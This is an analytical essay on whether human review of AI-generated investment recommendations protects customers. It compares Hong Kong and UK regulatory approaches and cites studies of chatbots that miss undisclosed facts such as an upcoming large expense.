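Reviewing a recommendation for accuracy would not excuse the firm if the recommendation was unsuitable. Hong Kong firms have a separate duty to recommend suitable investments, and under the circular they remain accountable for the output whatever precautions they took. The firm therefore also needs a suitability check, but it may treat the accuracy review as that check because a person has read and approved the recommendation.

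### When the SFC accepts less

Freshfields reads the circular as requiring a person to review all output before anyone acts on it. That would slow down a live conversation. If a client receives ten replies and a reviewer spends four minutes on each, the review takes 40 minutes, longer than a half-hour call with an adviser. A firm would do better to have the model gather information and then draft one written recommendation for a person to check.

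The SFC gives firms some flexibility, case by case, where having a person review every output may be impractical. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* gives the example of communication surveillance, in which software scans messages for signs of misconduct. Clifford Chance also reports that the flexibility depends on the use.

Firms have no standard substitute for the reviewer, so a firm without one would have to persuade the SFC that its other controls are good enough. That is a practical reason to talk to the regulator early. The surveillance example doesn't help much with client advice, either. A surveillance system may process thousands of harmless messages a day, and a compliance officer can look into the few it flags, whereas an investor may act on a recommendation the afternoon it arrives.

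### The banking regulator's version

Three months earlier, on 19 August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, had issued its own circular to them, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It covers customer-facing generative AI, including possible robo-advisers for investments and insurance.

The HKMA also wants a person in the process, but only "during the early stage" of a customer-facing launch, and it gives no date or test for when that stage ends. Relaxing the check makes sense for errors a bank can count, such as misquoted fees, because the bank can wait until they become rare. It makes less sense for missing facts, because if nobody asks customers about upcoming expenses, the early stage will look successful no matter how many of them have the 58-year-old's problem.

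The HKMA expects the reviewer to check for more than the SFC does. The reviewer has to ensure that outputs are "accurate and not misleading", and the HKMA's definition of hallucination includes answers that are incomplete or lack important information. Under that standard, a reviewer could object to the draft above without knowing about the illness. The draft tells the customer that the portfolio suits her but doesn't say that this assumes she won't need the money soon.

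The reviewer could add a sentence such as "This portfolio is unsuitable for money you may need within five years." The customer knows about the £60,000, so she might well stop when she reads it. A bank could put the same sentence in every such recommendation at almost no cost. The sentence would work less well for a customer who skims the letter or doesn't yet know how much the illness will cost.

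The HKMA also says that in the early stage, banks should let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene, as far as practicable. A bank that can't offer an opt-out should at least give customers a way to request a review. Like the EU's right to human intervention, these protections depend on the customer asking.

The HKMA also encourages banks to use AI to identify vulnerable customers who need more protection. This could help when customers don't raise a problem themselves. If software detected new payments to a clinic, it could send the 58-year-old's recommendation to an adviser, who would have a reason to call her. The bank would need to follow privacy law, and some customers would dislike having their payments read even if it helped them.

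### What has happened since

Most of the AI that these circulars anticipated is still used only within firms. MyComplianceOffice, which sells compliance software, cites a survey in which 75% of Hong Kong financial institutions were using, piloting or designing at least one application of generative AI. Assistants for employees were the most common. Firms were more cautious about using generative AI with customers because of concerns about accuracy and trust.

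Investors are nevertheless seeing more AI-written material. *Exercise Cautions When Investing with AI*, from Hong Kong's investor-education body, IFEC, says many institutions are adopting AI to offer investors more information and data. It warns that a model may give inaccurate answers if its training material is incomplete or out of date. The warning is useful, but an investor who checks every figure could still buy a fund that doesn't suit her.

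In March 2026 the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) also made it easier to try new services by inviting more kinds of firms to apply to a supervised testing programme. The IA regulates insurance and the MPFA regulates Hong Kong's compulsory workplace pensions. According to Timothy Loh LLP's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026), the expanded programme covers securities, asset management, insurance, pensions and stored-value payment services. The programme could produce better evidence on human review if firms recorded what their reviewers changed and later asked a sample of customers what the system had missed.

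The SFC was still relying on its 2024 circular in June 2026, when it repeated the circular's message in new guidance on cyberattacks, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

### The objection from central bankers

By then, officials elsewhere were questioning this kind of control. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, published by the trade publication Risk.net in May 2026, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before AI.

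The 58-year-old's case shows why this objection is strong. The firm made the mistake when it designed its questions, before there was any output to review. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations, the firm pays for 500 hours of work and still sends her the wrong one. A manager answerable for the whole process could fix those questions for every later customer. Reviewers might even make the firm less careful about design, because everyone assumes somebody later in the process will catch the errors.

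In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed AI agents that trade and make payments. As quoted by Burges Salmon, Breeden considered having a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic" and suggested that better governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. Seers (2026) described the speech in Reuters as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

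Firms had told the Bank of England much the same at three roundtables in late 2025. Participants said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes (Bank of England, 2026). They may be right, but they would also save money if regulators agreed.

The Hong Kong circular already includes much of what these officials want. It makes senior managers responsible for a model throughout its life and requires tests of the entire system. The disagreement is over whether also having a person read each recommendation adds enough to justify the cost.

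### The case for keeping the check

The FSB's consultation report of June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, includes human approval of every decision as one option. The FSB says this may be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. A recommendation about someone's retirement savings fits that description better than an automated payment does, because delaying the recommendation by a few days usually does little harm.

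The report also describes lighter forms of oversight, such as having a person step in when the AI's confidence is low or when software detects that a customer is frustrated. Neither would help the 58-year-old. Her answers are consistent, so nothing obvious would lower the model's confidence, and she thinks she has received good advice, so she isn't frustrated. Shankar S, an individual who responded to the consultation, objects that such triggers depend on the system they are supposed to oversee. A model can't reliably flag cases for human review if it can't detect what information it is missing.

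Another response, Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, warns that firms may mistake monitoring a system's performance for verifying a particular output before someone relies on it. If a well-run process gets 99% of 10,000 recommendations right, 100 customers still receive a wrong one. A firm that is answerable for the process may compensate them later, but only if they find out and complain.

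Checking individual recommendations can also improve the process. The FSB suggests that firms track when people override the AI and use the patterns to improve the system. It also wants firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything. If advisers called 200 customers before sending their recommendations and found six with large bills coming, the firm would learn, before those six lost money, that its questions were inadequate.

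This argument supports a different check from the one in the SFC's circular. Software can compare a quoted fee with a fund's documents, so paying people to do only that will become harder to justify. Devin cautions that one AI system monitoring another may share its weaknesses, which is a reason to keep people checking a sample. But the time saved on checking fees would be better spent asking customers what they might need the money for, because a second program reading the same file would have no more information about the 58-year-old's partner than the first.

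## United Kingdom: suggestions for groups, and customers who do not fit them

Since 6 April 2026, British firms with the right permission have been able to suggest an investment or a pension choice to a customer without assessing whether it suits her in particular. The FCA calls this service targeted support. A firm designs a suggestion for a group of people who have certain things in common, assesses whether it suits the group, and then gives it to customers who belong to the group.

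The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve around 23 million consumers. Checking on each of them with a half-hour call would occupy about 7,700 advisers for a year, if each adviser could spend 1,500 hours a year on calls alone.

### How a group suggestion works

The firm starts with a situation, such as having a lot of cash and no investments. It then defines segments, which are groups of customers in that situation with common characteristics, and writes one ready-made suggestion for each segment, according to the law firm Linklaters. In a hypothetical example, the segment might be people aged 50 to 65 with at least £50,000 in cash and no expensive debts, and the suggestion might be to move the money into a fund with 70% in shares.

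The rule quoted by A&O Shearman requires a suggestion to be "suitable for an individual in the consumer segment for which it is developed". A firm therefore has to consider the kind of person in the segment, but does not have to assess each actual customer.

Firms may use assumptions to limit the number of characteristics. For example, a firm could assume that people in the segment have no large bill coming, instead of asking them. But Linklaters explains that the firm must judge suitability from the common characteristics alone, not the assumptions. Our invented firm would have to decide whether 70% in shares suits people aged 50 to 65 with £50,000 in cash, some of whom will need that cash next year. A careful firm would probably decide that it doesn't, and add "does not expect to spend the money within five years" to the definition of the segment. It would then have to find out whether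 each customer meets that condition.

Firms also have reasons to ask customers for less information. Data protection law requires them to collect no more personal information than they need, and Linklaters notes that this duty and the Equality Act both apply to the design of segments. The accountancy firm KPMG (2025) lists capturing the right amount of data and calibrating the segments among the most significant challenges. It expects firms to find it much easier to provide targeted support to existing customers, because they already hold more data about them.

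The firm must also label the service as targeted support and help customers understand that it is based on limited information. This is useful to a customer who wonders what the firm doesn't know, but it won't identify which missing fact matters.

### When the firm has to stop

A firm must not give a customer the suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, something indicating that the suggestion may be unsuitable for her. That knowledge can come from information she volunteers, according to *Targeted support*, a summary of the rules by the law firm CMS.

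The wording is stricter in one way than the rule for ordinary investment advice. A provider of targeted support has to stop when there is a sign that its suggestion *may* be unsuitable, whereas an adviser may rely on a customer's answers unless they are "manifestly" wrong or incomplete. However, the provider usually has less information about the customer that could reveal such a sign.

The 58-year-old with £120,000 and a sick partner could meet this rule in several ways:

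| What the firm asks or already has | What happens to her |
|---|---|
| It limits the segment to people who won't need the money within five years, and asks | She mentions the £60,000 and falls outside the segment |
| It doesn't ask, but she types "my partner is ill and we'll have bills to pay" into its chat window | The firm has the information and should stop, provided that its software or staff connect the remark to the suggestion |
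| It is her bank, and her current account shows payments to a clinic | Uncertain, because the firm could argue that a few payments did not show that she would need a large sum |
| It has never dealt with her before, and asks only about her age, savings and debts | She receives the suggestion |

In the first two cases she might belong to another segment, for people who will need their money soon, with a suggestion to keep it in cash. If the firm has no such segment, it has nothing suitable to suggest, and it would be sensible to refer her to an adviser who can look at her whole position. If the adviser charged 2% of her savings, the £2,400 fee would be much less than the £12,600 that the missing fact cost her when shares fell, but she would have to pay it without knowing whether shares would fall. A customer with £5,000 may not find an adviser at a price worth paying, so a customer excluded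 from targeted support can end up with no help.

The firm could also make the suggestion safer for people it fails to identify. Suppose it told everybody in the segment to keep £20,000 in cash and invest only the rest. The 58-year-old would invest £100,000, which would fall to £79,000 with the same percentage loss as in the earlier example. After she paid the £60,000, she would have £39,000 left instead of £34,800. The reserve removes a third of the damage without anyone learning about the illness, but customers who didn't need it would have a lower expected return.

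### Who counts as vulnerable

The FCA's guidance groups the causes of vulnerability under four drivers. These cover more than the special circumstances that make a recommendation wrong. The last column below gives examples of when they would matter to a recommendation.

| Driver | Examples | How it could change a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Physical illness, disability, poor mental health | She may have to stop work years before the retirement date on the form |
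| Life events | Bereavement, divorce, job loss, caring for someone | A widow's inheritance may have to replace her husband's income |
| Resilience | Small savings, heavy debts, irregular earnings | One car repair could force her to sell an investment |
| Capability | Little knowledge of finance, difficulty with reading or computers | She may have misunderstood the question about risk |

The FCA's 2024 Financial Lives survey found that about half of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. That makes vulnerability too broad to trigger human review on its own. A firm with 10,000 new customers would have to call about 5,000 of them, and many would need only the standard recommendation. For example, a deaf customer may need a different way to communicate with the firm but the same portfolio as a hearing customer in similar circumstances.

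The trigger would also be too narrow. Someone who plans to give her daughter £60,000 for a house next year has none of the four drivers, yet the 70% portfolio is as wrong for her as for the woman with the sick partner. Asking customers when they will need the money identifies both women without requiring either to disclose health information.

Firms cannot count on customers to volunteer these things. Some will worry that a bank will treat them differently if it knows they are ill, and some won't want to discuss a death with a stranger. Others won't think of themselves as vulnerable. The 58-year-old is healthy, has savings and has owned funds before. She comes under life events because of her partner, but she may well think that only he is vulnerable.

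### Looking for signs in customers' data

Software may be able to find signs of a problem that a customer hasn't told the firm about. It can check transactions for a change in pattern, such as a salary that stops, a new payment to a funeral director or a run of missed bills. It can transcribe recorded calls and search the transcripts, along with emails and chat messages, for phrases like "since my husband died". It can also look for less direct signs in speech, such as long pauses or repeated requests to explain something.

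Linklaters warns that automation can also work against vulnerable customers if it removes the nuance of a conversation with a person. A firm that replaces its telephone line with a web form will have fewer calls for the software to analyse.

Mills considers continuous monitoring better than periodic review and manual sampling because a firm could step in earlier when customers get into difficulty. This is an advantage for customers whose lives change after they invest. If a customer's salary stops, the firm can see it the next month, whereas a yearly letter might arrive ten months too late.

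Transactions are much less useful for finding future expenses, because they record the past. The 58-year-old's £60,000 won't appear in her account until she pays it. The illness may not appear there either, since Britain's National Health Service provides most treatment without charge. Her partner might pay any private bills from his own account, and an investment firm that doesn't run her current account wouldn't see any of these payments.

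The software will also flag people who have no problem. Suppose 200 of a firm's 10,000 customers have a large bill coming because of an illness, and the software flags 60% of them and 4% of everyone else. It would flag 512 people, of whom 120 have the bill. Half-hour calls to all 512 would take 256 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to call every customer. But 80 of the 200 would still get the wrong recommendation, and 392 people would get a call they didn't need, in some cases about a subject they would rather not discuss.

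The privacy objection is that a customer gave her bank these records so that it could make payments, and did not agree to let it infer who in her family is ill. She may have deliberately kept the illness to herself. The bank's guess could also be wrong, and once it is recorded, another department could use it to set a price or refuse a loan. Mills warns that AI could make prices opaque and individual, and exploit customers' vulnerabilities. He also expects that smart watches and rings may eventually supply data about people's location, routine and physical state, which would make the inferences more accurate and the objection stronger.

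A firm can meet part of the objection by using a flag only to hold a recommendation and ask the customer a neutral question, such as whether she expects to need any of the money soon, and then deleting the flag. But the firm could ask every customer that question without inferring anything about anyone's health. The case for reading transactions is therefore stronger after the customer has invested, when nobody is asking her anything, than before.

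### Five roles, and two different people

In the July 2026 review, Mills describes AI's growing independence by what is left for a person to do. The review lists the examples below among possible uses of AI in firms' dealings with customers.

| Person's role | What the AI does | Example | Who the person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task on request | Summarises a customer's details or drafts a letter explaining why advice is suitable | The adviser |
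| Collaborator | Plans and acts jointly with the person | Builds a budget or savings plan step by step | The customer |
| Consultant | Takes the lead, with the person giving guidance | Compares products across the market and recommends one | The adviser |
| Approver | Prepares an action and waits for permission | Switches savings to another provider | The customer |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Moves balances and pays bills across providers | The customer |

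Mills doesn't expect every service to move all the way down the list. He also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If software already assesses an application without a person, replacing that software with AI doesn't remove a person from the process.

The last column matters a great deal when facts are missing. An adviser who signs off a recommendation can recognise that 70% in shares is too much for someone who needs half her money soon, but may not know that she needs it. A customer who approves the same step knows about the £60,000 but may not see why it matters. If both are called "the human", a firm could move approval from its advisers to its customers and claim to have kept a person in charge, even though the only person trained to spot the mistake no longer approves the recommendation.

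The observer's role is riskier still when circumstances change. A customer might let an agent invest all but £5,000 of her savings, then learn six months later that her partner is ill. Her limits are now wrong, but the agent will keep following them until she remembers to change them. Similarly, Mills says one-time consent may be inadequate if the system then acts for the customer indefinitely. In a survey of 5,026 consumers for the FCA, 20% said they would probably or definitely use an AI tool that could act on its own within preset instructions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

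### Risk and reversibility

Mills thinks firms should decide where to involve a person based on how risky an activity is and whether somebody can undo it. Routine actions that are easy to reverse can run automatically. Firms need stronger controls where an action involves a lot of money or materially affects a customer.

Matching the amount of human review to how easily a decision can be reversed works well for simple cases. If software moves £10,000 to an easy-access account with a better rate, the customer can move it back tomorrow, so checking first would add little. If it puts the money into an account that she can't touch for a year, somebody should first find out whether she will need it. Giving up a guaranteed pension for a lump sum needs even more care, because she may never be able to get the pension back.

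Shares are harder to classify. The 58-year-old can sell her fund on any working day, so the transaction looks easy to reverse, but selling will not bring back the money she lost when the market fell. A firm would let her recommendation through if it applied the test to the transaction, but would hold it if it applied the test to the possible loss. Mills's concern with what materially affects the customer supports applying it to the loss, but a firm in a hurry could easily apply it to the transaction.

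A mistake can also be reversed only if someone notices it. An unsuitable portfolio is cheap to correct in the first week but may be very expensive to correct after a year, and a customer who believes the advice was good has no reason to look at it again.

Mills adds that a model can perform well in general and still be unreliable in the cases that matter most. Suppose a firm's software gives suitable recommendations to every customer except the 2% who have a large bill coming. If the firm classified the activity as low-risk because of the 98% success rate, it would remove the check from the customers the software fails.

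### What a reviewer's job has to include

In Mills's view, a firm that says a person is in the loop must also be clear about what it expects the reviewer to do, what information the reviewer receives, when the reviewer can intervene, how the firm records a challenge, and how a case reaches somebody more senior.

For investment recommendations, a firm could fill in the list like this:

- **Task:** decide whether the portfolio suits this customer, including whether she may need the money early. Checking that the portfolio matches the form is only part of the job.
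- **Information:** her answers, the full conversation with any chatbot, and what the firm already knows from her other accounts, as far as privacy law allows.
- **Power to intervene:** hold the recommendation before she sees it, and telephone her without asking a manager.
- **Record of challenge:** what the reviewer doubted, what the customer said and what changed.
- **Escalation:** a named specialist for cases such as a recent death or signs that a relative is controlling the money.

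The list is valuable because it shows when a reviewer's job is impossible. Even a diligent reviewer could not have discovered the partner's illness with four minutes per case, a summary of the form and no permission to telephone. Anyone who read that job description would see the problem before it affected a customer. But the five items leave out how many cases a reviewer handles in a day, which a firm should also write down.

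The review is advice to the FCA, so its list does not bind firms. Firms must, however, follow the Consumer Duty, existing rules that require them to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. Mills thinks the Duty applies straightforwardly when AI supports a person's decision, but that firms find it harder to produce evidence of good outcomes as the AI acts more independently. He also thinks firms may still need people for complex or sensitive issues.

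### The access argument

The main argument against checking every recommendation is that most people get no recommendation. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, and Mills connects this gap with two other problems. Just 30% have life insurance or cover for lost income, and £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. An extra percentage point of interest on that money would earn savers £3 billion a year.

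Mills thinks AI could go further than targeted support by tailoring a firm's suggestions to a person instead of a group. He recommends that the FCA consider allowing this later, if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors. Firms told the review that they are at a disadvantage because they are not allowed to give the personal help that people already get from unregulated general-purpose chatbots. A check does not protect customers if it is so slow or expensive that they use one of those chatbots instead.

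Leaders of wealth and advice firms broadly welcomed the review, especially the parts about cutting the cost of advice, according to Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026). They would benefit from cheaper advice themselves, though their argument for it could still be right.

The consumer-protection reply is that some advice leaves a customer worse off than no advice. Without the recommendation, the 58-year-old would have kept her £120,000 in cash and had £60,000 left after paying the £60,000. With it, she had £34,800 after the fall in shares. CMS reports that the FCA's stated purpose for targeted support is to put consumers "in a better position". A suggestion can do that for most people in a segment and still leave her worse off, and the others' gains don't compensate her.

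Both sides can be right because they are mostly thinking about different recommendations. Much of the money lost through poor saving could be recovered by moving cash to another easy-access account. A missing fact rarely does harm there, so a reviewer would add cost for little benefit. Missing facts do the most damage when a customer invests in shares, locks money away or borrows. The access argument is weaker for those decisions, especially against a check as cheap as one more question on a form. It is strongest against requiring an adviser to speak to every customer, because that would make the service too expensive for many of the people it is for.

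More personal suggestions could help or hurt people like the 58-year-old. A conversation that follows up a remark about her partner would serve her better than a suggestion made for a group defined by age and savings. But a lower error rate doesn't show whether the AI asked the right questions, and the FCA would need evidence on both before it relaxed the rules.

### The regulator's response

The FCA replied to the review on 19 October 2026 in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer (Rusu, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu promised that the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents that act for customers. The framework would cover the agents' identity, their authority and who is accountable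 for them, but the FCA set no deadline for it.

Rusu also said that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. This should help with breakdowns that firms notice, but it would probably not catch a questionnaire that leaves out upcoming expenses, because the system would be working as designed and no one would log an incident.

On the same day the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. The examples respond to a parliamentary committee that wanted practical guidance by the end of the year, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and resilience to disruption. They add no new requirements, but Latham & Watkins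 expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples.

Comparing results across groups of customers is a good way to find harm that an average conceals, but it can miss harm to customers who don't disclose their circumstances. Suppose 1,000 of a firm's 10,000 customers are seriously ill or recently bereaved, and only 200 have told the firm. Without extra support, 20% of these customers have to sell at a loss, compared with 5% of other customers. The firm's support reduces the rate among the 200 to 5%. The rate among the remaining 9,800 is 6.2%, because they include the 800 who haven't told the firm. The test would show known vulnerable customers doing slightly better than everyone else, even though 160 of those 800 were selling at a loss. To detect this harm, the firm would have to ask a random sample of all its customers about their circumstances.

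The examples also cover bought-in technology. The FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). Firms remain responsible for AI services that other companies supply, so a bank can't blame the supplier if a bought-in chatbot never asks customers when they will need their money.

Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in the opinion article *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. This complaint is understandable from firms that want to know in advance whether a particular check is enough, but a precise rule would also have drawbacks. A firm told to review every recommendation for four minutes, for example, could comply without ever contacting a customer.

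The FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said in October that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). On 24 November the FCA followed the examples with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or use AI agents in finance. It warned that firms must communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026). Transparency would help the 58-year-old most if it covered the firm's assumptions about when she would need the money.

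## Chatbots: the circumstances a customer does not mention

A language model bases its recommendation on the text it receives, which includes the customer's messages, instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and anything else the company supplies, such as notes from earlier conversations. The model builds its reply in small pieces, each a likely continuation of everything so far. If the customer leaves something out, the reply will tend to suit the kind of person who usually writes such a message. This is a little like targeted support, except that nobody has defined the group or checked that the suggestion suits it.

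A recommendation can fail to account for a decisive fact because the customer did not mention it, the model's questions did not cover it, or the model had it but gave it too little weight.

### When the customer does not say it

People tell chatbots fairly little about their finances. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to describe their finances to a language model that had no information about them, and to include anything that would help it advise them. The 952 usable descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

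Only 6% of respondents mentioned liquidity, meaning access to cash, but GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 84% of its replies, mostly because it tends to recommend an emergency fund. The study's main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

The model's usual advice therefore makes up for some of what customers leave out. But one reply in the study suggests setting aside three to six months' essential expenses. For someone who spends £2,500 a month, that is £7,500 to £15,000, far less than the £60,000 that the 58-year-old with the sick partner will need. The same reply recommends share funds only for money that can stay invested for at least five years. That advice would help her more, provided she reads that far and connects it with her partner's illness.

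Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much the missing facts matter. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about money and health without giving any personal details. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular person whose profile it could read. For highly vulnerable people, who had several problems at once, such as heavy debts and a chronic illness, the ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

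The researchers then added up to five facts about the person to each question. Scores for the highly vulnerable group rose to almost 4, still about a point below the scores the judge gave when it couldn't see the profile. The exact numbers may be off because no human experts checked the judge's ratings, but the direction is more credible because it was the same for all three models and for both money and health questions.

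The researchers also showed people a list of 14 facts and asked which they would mention to a chatbot. For financial questions, people's top five included, on average, almost four of the five facts that professionals considered most relevant. In practice, people may leave out facts they say they would disclose. The result is still encouraging, because many customers may recognise an important fact when they are shown it.

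### Why a confidence score may not flag the problem

A firm might plan to send a case to a human reviewer whenever the model's confidence score is low. This score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Software can calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to its words, prompt the model to rate its confidence in the answer, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

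Suppose the 58-year-old types, "I have £120,000 for my retirement. I've owned funds before and I can live with a bad year. What should I do with it?" The chatbot suggests putting 70% in shares and says it is 95% confident. When she asks whether it is sure, it goes through the reasoning again and reaches the same answer, which is sound for the facts she gave. If she had added that she needed £60,000 within 18 months, a good answer would have been to keep that money in cash.

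Suppose 1,000 customers send exactly her first message, and 20 of them have a large bill coming that makes the recommendation wrong. Because the messages are identical, even a better model could not tell these customers apart, and the most accurate score it could give each of them is 98%. If the firm holds cases that score below 95%, all 1,000 go through, and if it raises the threshold to 99%, it holds all 1,000.

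Real messages vary, and one of the 20 might contain a hint that lowers the score. Confidence scores are more useful when the difficulty is in the text, such as an ambiguous question. But they can't reliably detect a fact that nothing in the conversation hints at.

In *Same Person, Different Advice* (October 2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues demonstrated a further weakness of repeating the question. They gave profiles of 800 real American households to seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in shares. Repeating the same prompt changed the answer by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

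Each household had also said twice, two years apart, how willing it was to take risk. In the full survey panel, 41% of households changed their answer. Swapping one answer for the other, with every other fact the same, moved the recommended share by 10 to 16 points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Some people had probably changed their minds for good reason, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But a separate six-month retest, with no crisis in between, still produced swings of 11 to 18 points. A firm that measured confidence by repeating the prompt would see steady advice and not realise that it depended on an answer the customer might not give again.

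### When the model does not ask

A chatbot can ask for what the customer left out. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well one did this. Each participant read a short story about an investor with three preferences, such as regular dividends, and then played that investor in a conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and had a list of topics to cover. It kept asking questions until it judged that it had covered them. The final analysis included 60 people.

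| Investor | Preferences the human expert identified | Preferences the model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative, seeking income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-takers. Some errors occurred because participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock". In others, the model recorded preferences that contradicted what the participant had said, especially when the participant was unsure or inconsistent.

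Each participant then discussed four stocks with the chatbot and ranked them. The researchers compared this ranking with an expert's by using Spearman's rank correlation, which for four stocks without ties is

ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²) / 10

where each d is the difference between a stock's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and swapping only the top two stocks scores 0.8.

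Participants averaged 0.11 with a chatbot that had no information about the investor, 0.48 with one that had a mostly correct profile, and −0.23 with one that had a mostly wrong profile. A mostly wrong profile therefore seems to have been worse than no profile at all.

Participants gave the personalised and unpersonalised chatbots similar ratings for trust and for understanding their needs. In a separate comparison, they were more willing to use an extroverted chatbot than a conscientious one, although they ranked the stocks less well with it. A firm therefore can't assume that satisfied customers received suitable advice.

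The study was small, its participants were playing roles, and each investor type had only three conversations with the human expert. Llama-3.1 8B is also much less capable than current models, which would probably confuse fewer preferences. But the interview covered topics such as industry sectors and dividends, so a better model that kept to those topics could still miss a £60,000 bill.

Some evidence from law suggests that newer models still answer too soon. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (November 2026), attorneys examined chatbots' legal advice and criticised them for answering without understanding the user's situation and aims. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries. When users asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 recommended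 steps such as filing for bankruptcy. Filing might stop the sale, but whether it is wise depends on the person's other circumstances. These examples don't show how often chatbots make the same mistake with financial questions, but a customer who asks which fund to buy could easily get a good answer to that question when they needed to ask a different one.

### When the model has the fact but underweights it

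A chatbot can mention a fact about a customer without letting it affect the recommendation. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a set of test questions for language models, includes a person who owes $12,000 on credit cards at 24% interest and asks which cryptocurrencies to buy. The debt costs about $2,880 a year in interest, so paying it off is equivalent to a guaranteed 24% return. An answer fails if it mentions the debt in passing and then gives investment advice. This standard is sensible because a hurried reviewer might see the word "debt" and assume the model had taken it into account.

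In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) looked for this problem across 1,000 fictional clients they created, whose age, income, savings, debts, investment timeline and other characteristics varied almost independently of one another. They had four OpenAI models build a portfolio for each client from 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the portfolios from the clients' characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

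Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for the amount in shares with GPT-4o and 55% with the newer GPT-5.4. Ross and Lo summarise this concentration by squaring each characteristic's share of the weight and adding the results. The total would be 0.1 if ten characteristics counted equally and 1 if only one counted. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares. Requiring the models to search the web first lowered the weight on risk tolerance only slightly, to 81% for GPT-4o and 51% for GPT-5.4.

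Ross and Lo accept that there is no single correct portfolio for a client, but argue that no one characteristic should come close to determining it. Their argument is persuasive even if risk tolerance should matter a great deal and nobody knows its correct weight. It also fits the Canadian distinction between risk tolerance and risk capacity. The 58-year-old could mention the £60,000 and still be advised to put too much in shares if the model gave more weight to her remark about living with a bad year.

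GPT-5.4 relied less on risk tolerance than GPT-4o did, but the October test by Bakshi and colleagues shows that later models can still rely heavily on it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of the 100 households that rated their willingness to take risk at 0 out of 10, whatever their age or wealth. Age clearly mattered for the households most willing to take risk. The seven models recommended an average of 85% in shares for those under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over.

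A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time is unlikely to spot this pattern, because each portfolio can look reasonable on its own. A firm can find it by changing one fact and running the conversation again. If adding "I need £60,000 in 18 months" barely changes the recommended amount in shares, the firm should fix the system before relying on reviewers to catch unsuitable recommendations.

### Signals that can bring in a person

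Several signals can stop a recommendation and send the case to an adviser:

| Signal | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A required question | A bill the customer knows about but hadn't thought to mention | Circumstances the question doesn't cover |
| A contradiction | A wish for high growth from someone who says she can't afford a loss | Answers that agree with each other but are incomplete |
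| A stated life event | "My husband died in March", in the middle of a question about savings rates | Events the customer keeps to herself |
| Account data | A salary that has stopped | Most future expenses, and accounts at other banks |
| A second model looking for gaps | An assumption that nobody has checked with the customer | The missing fact itself, until somebody asks |

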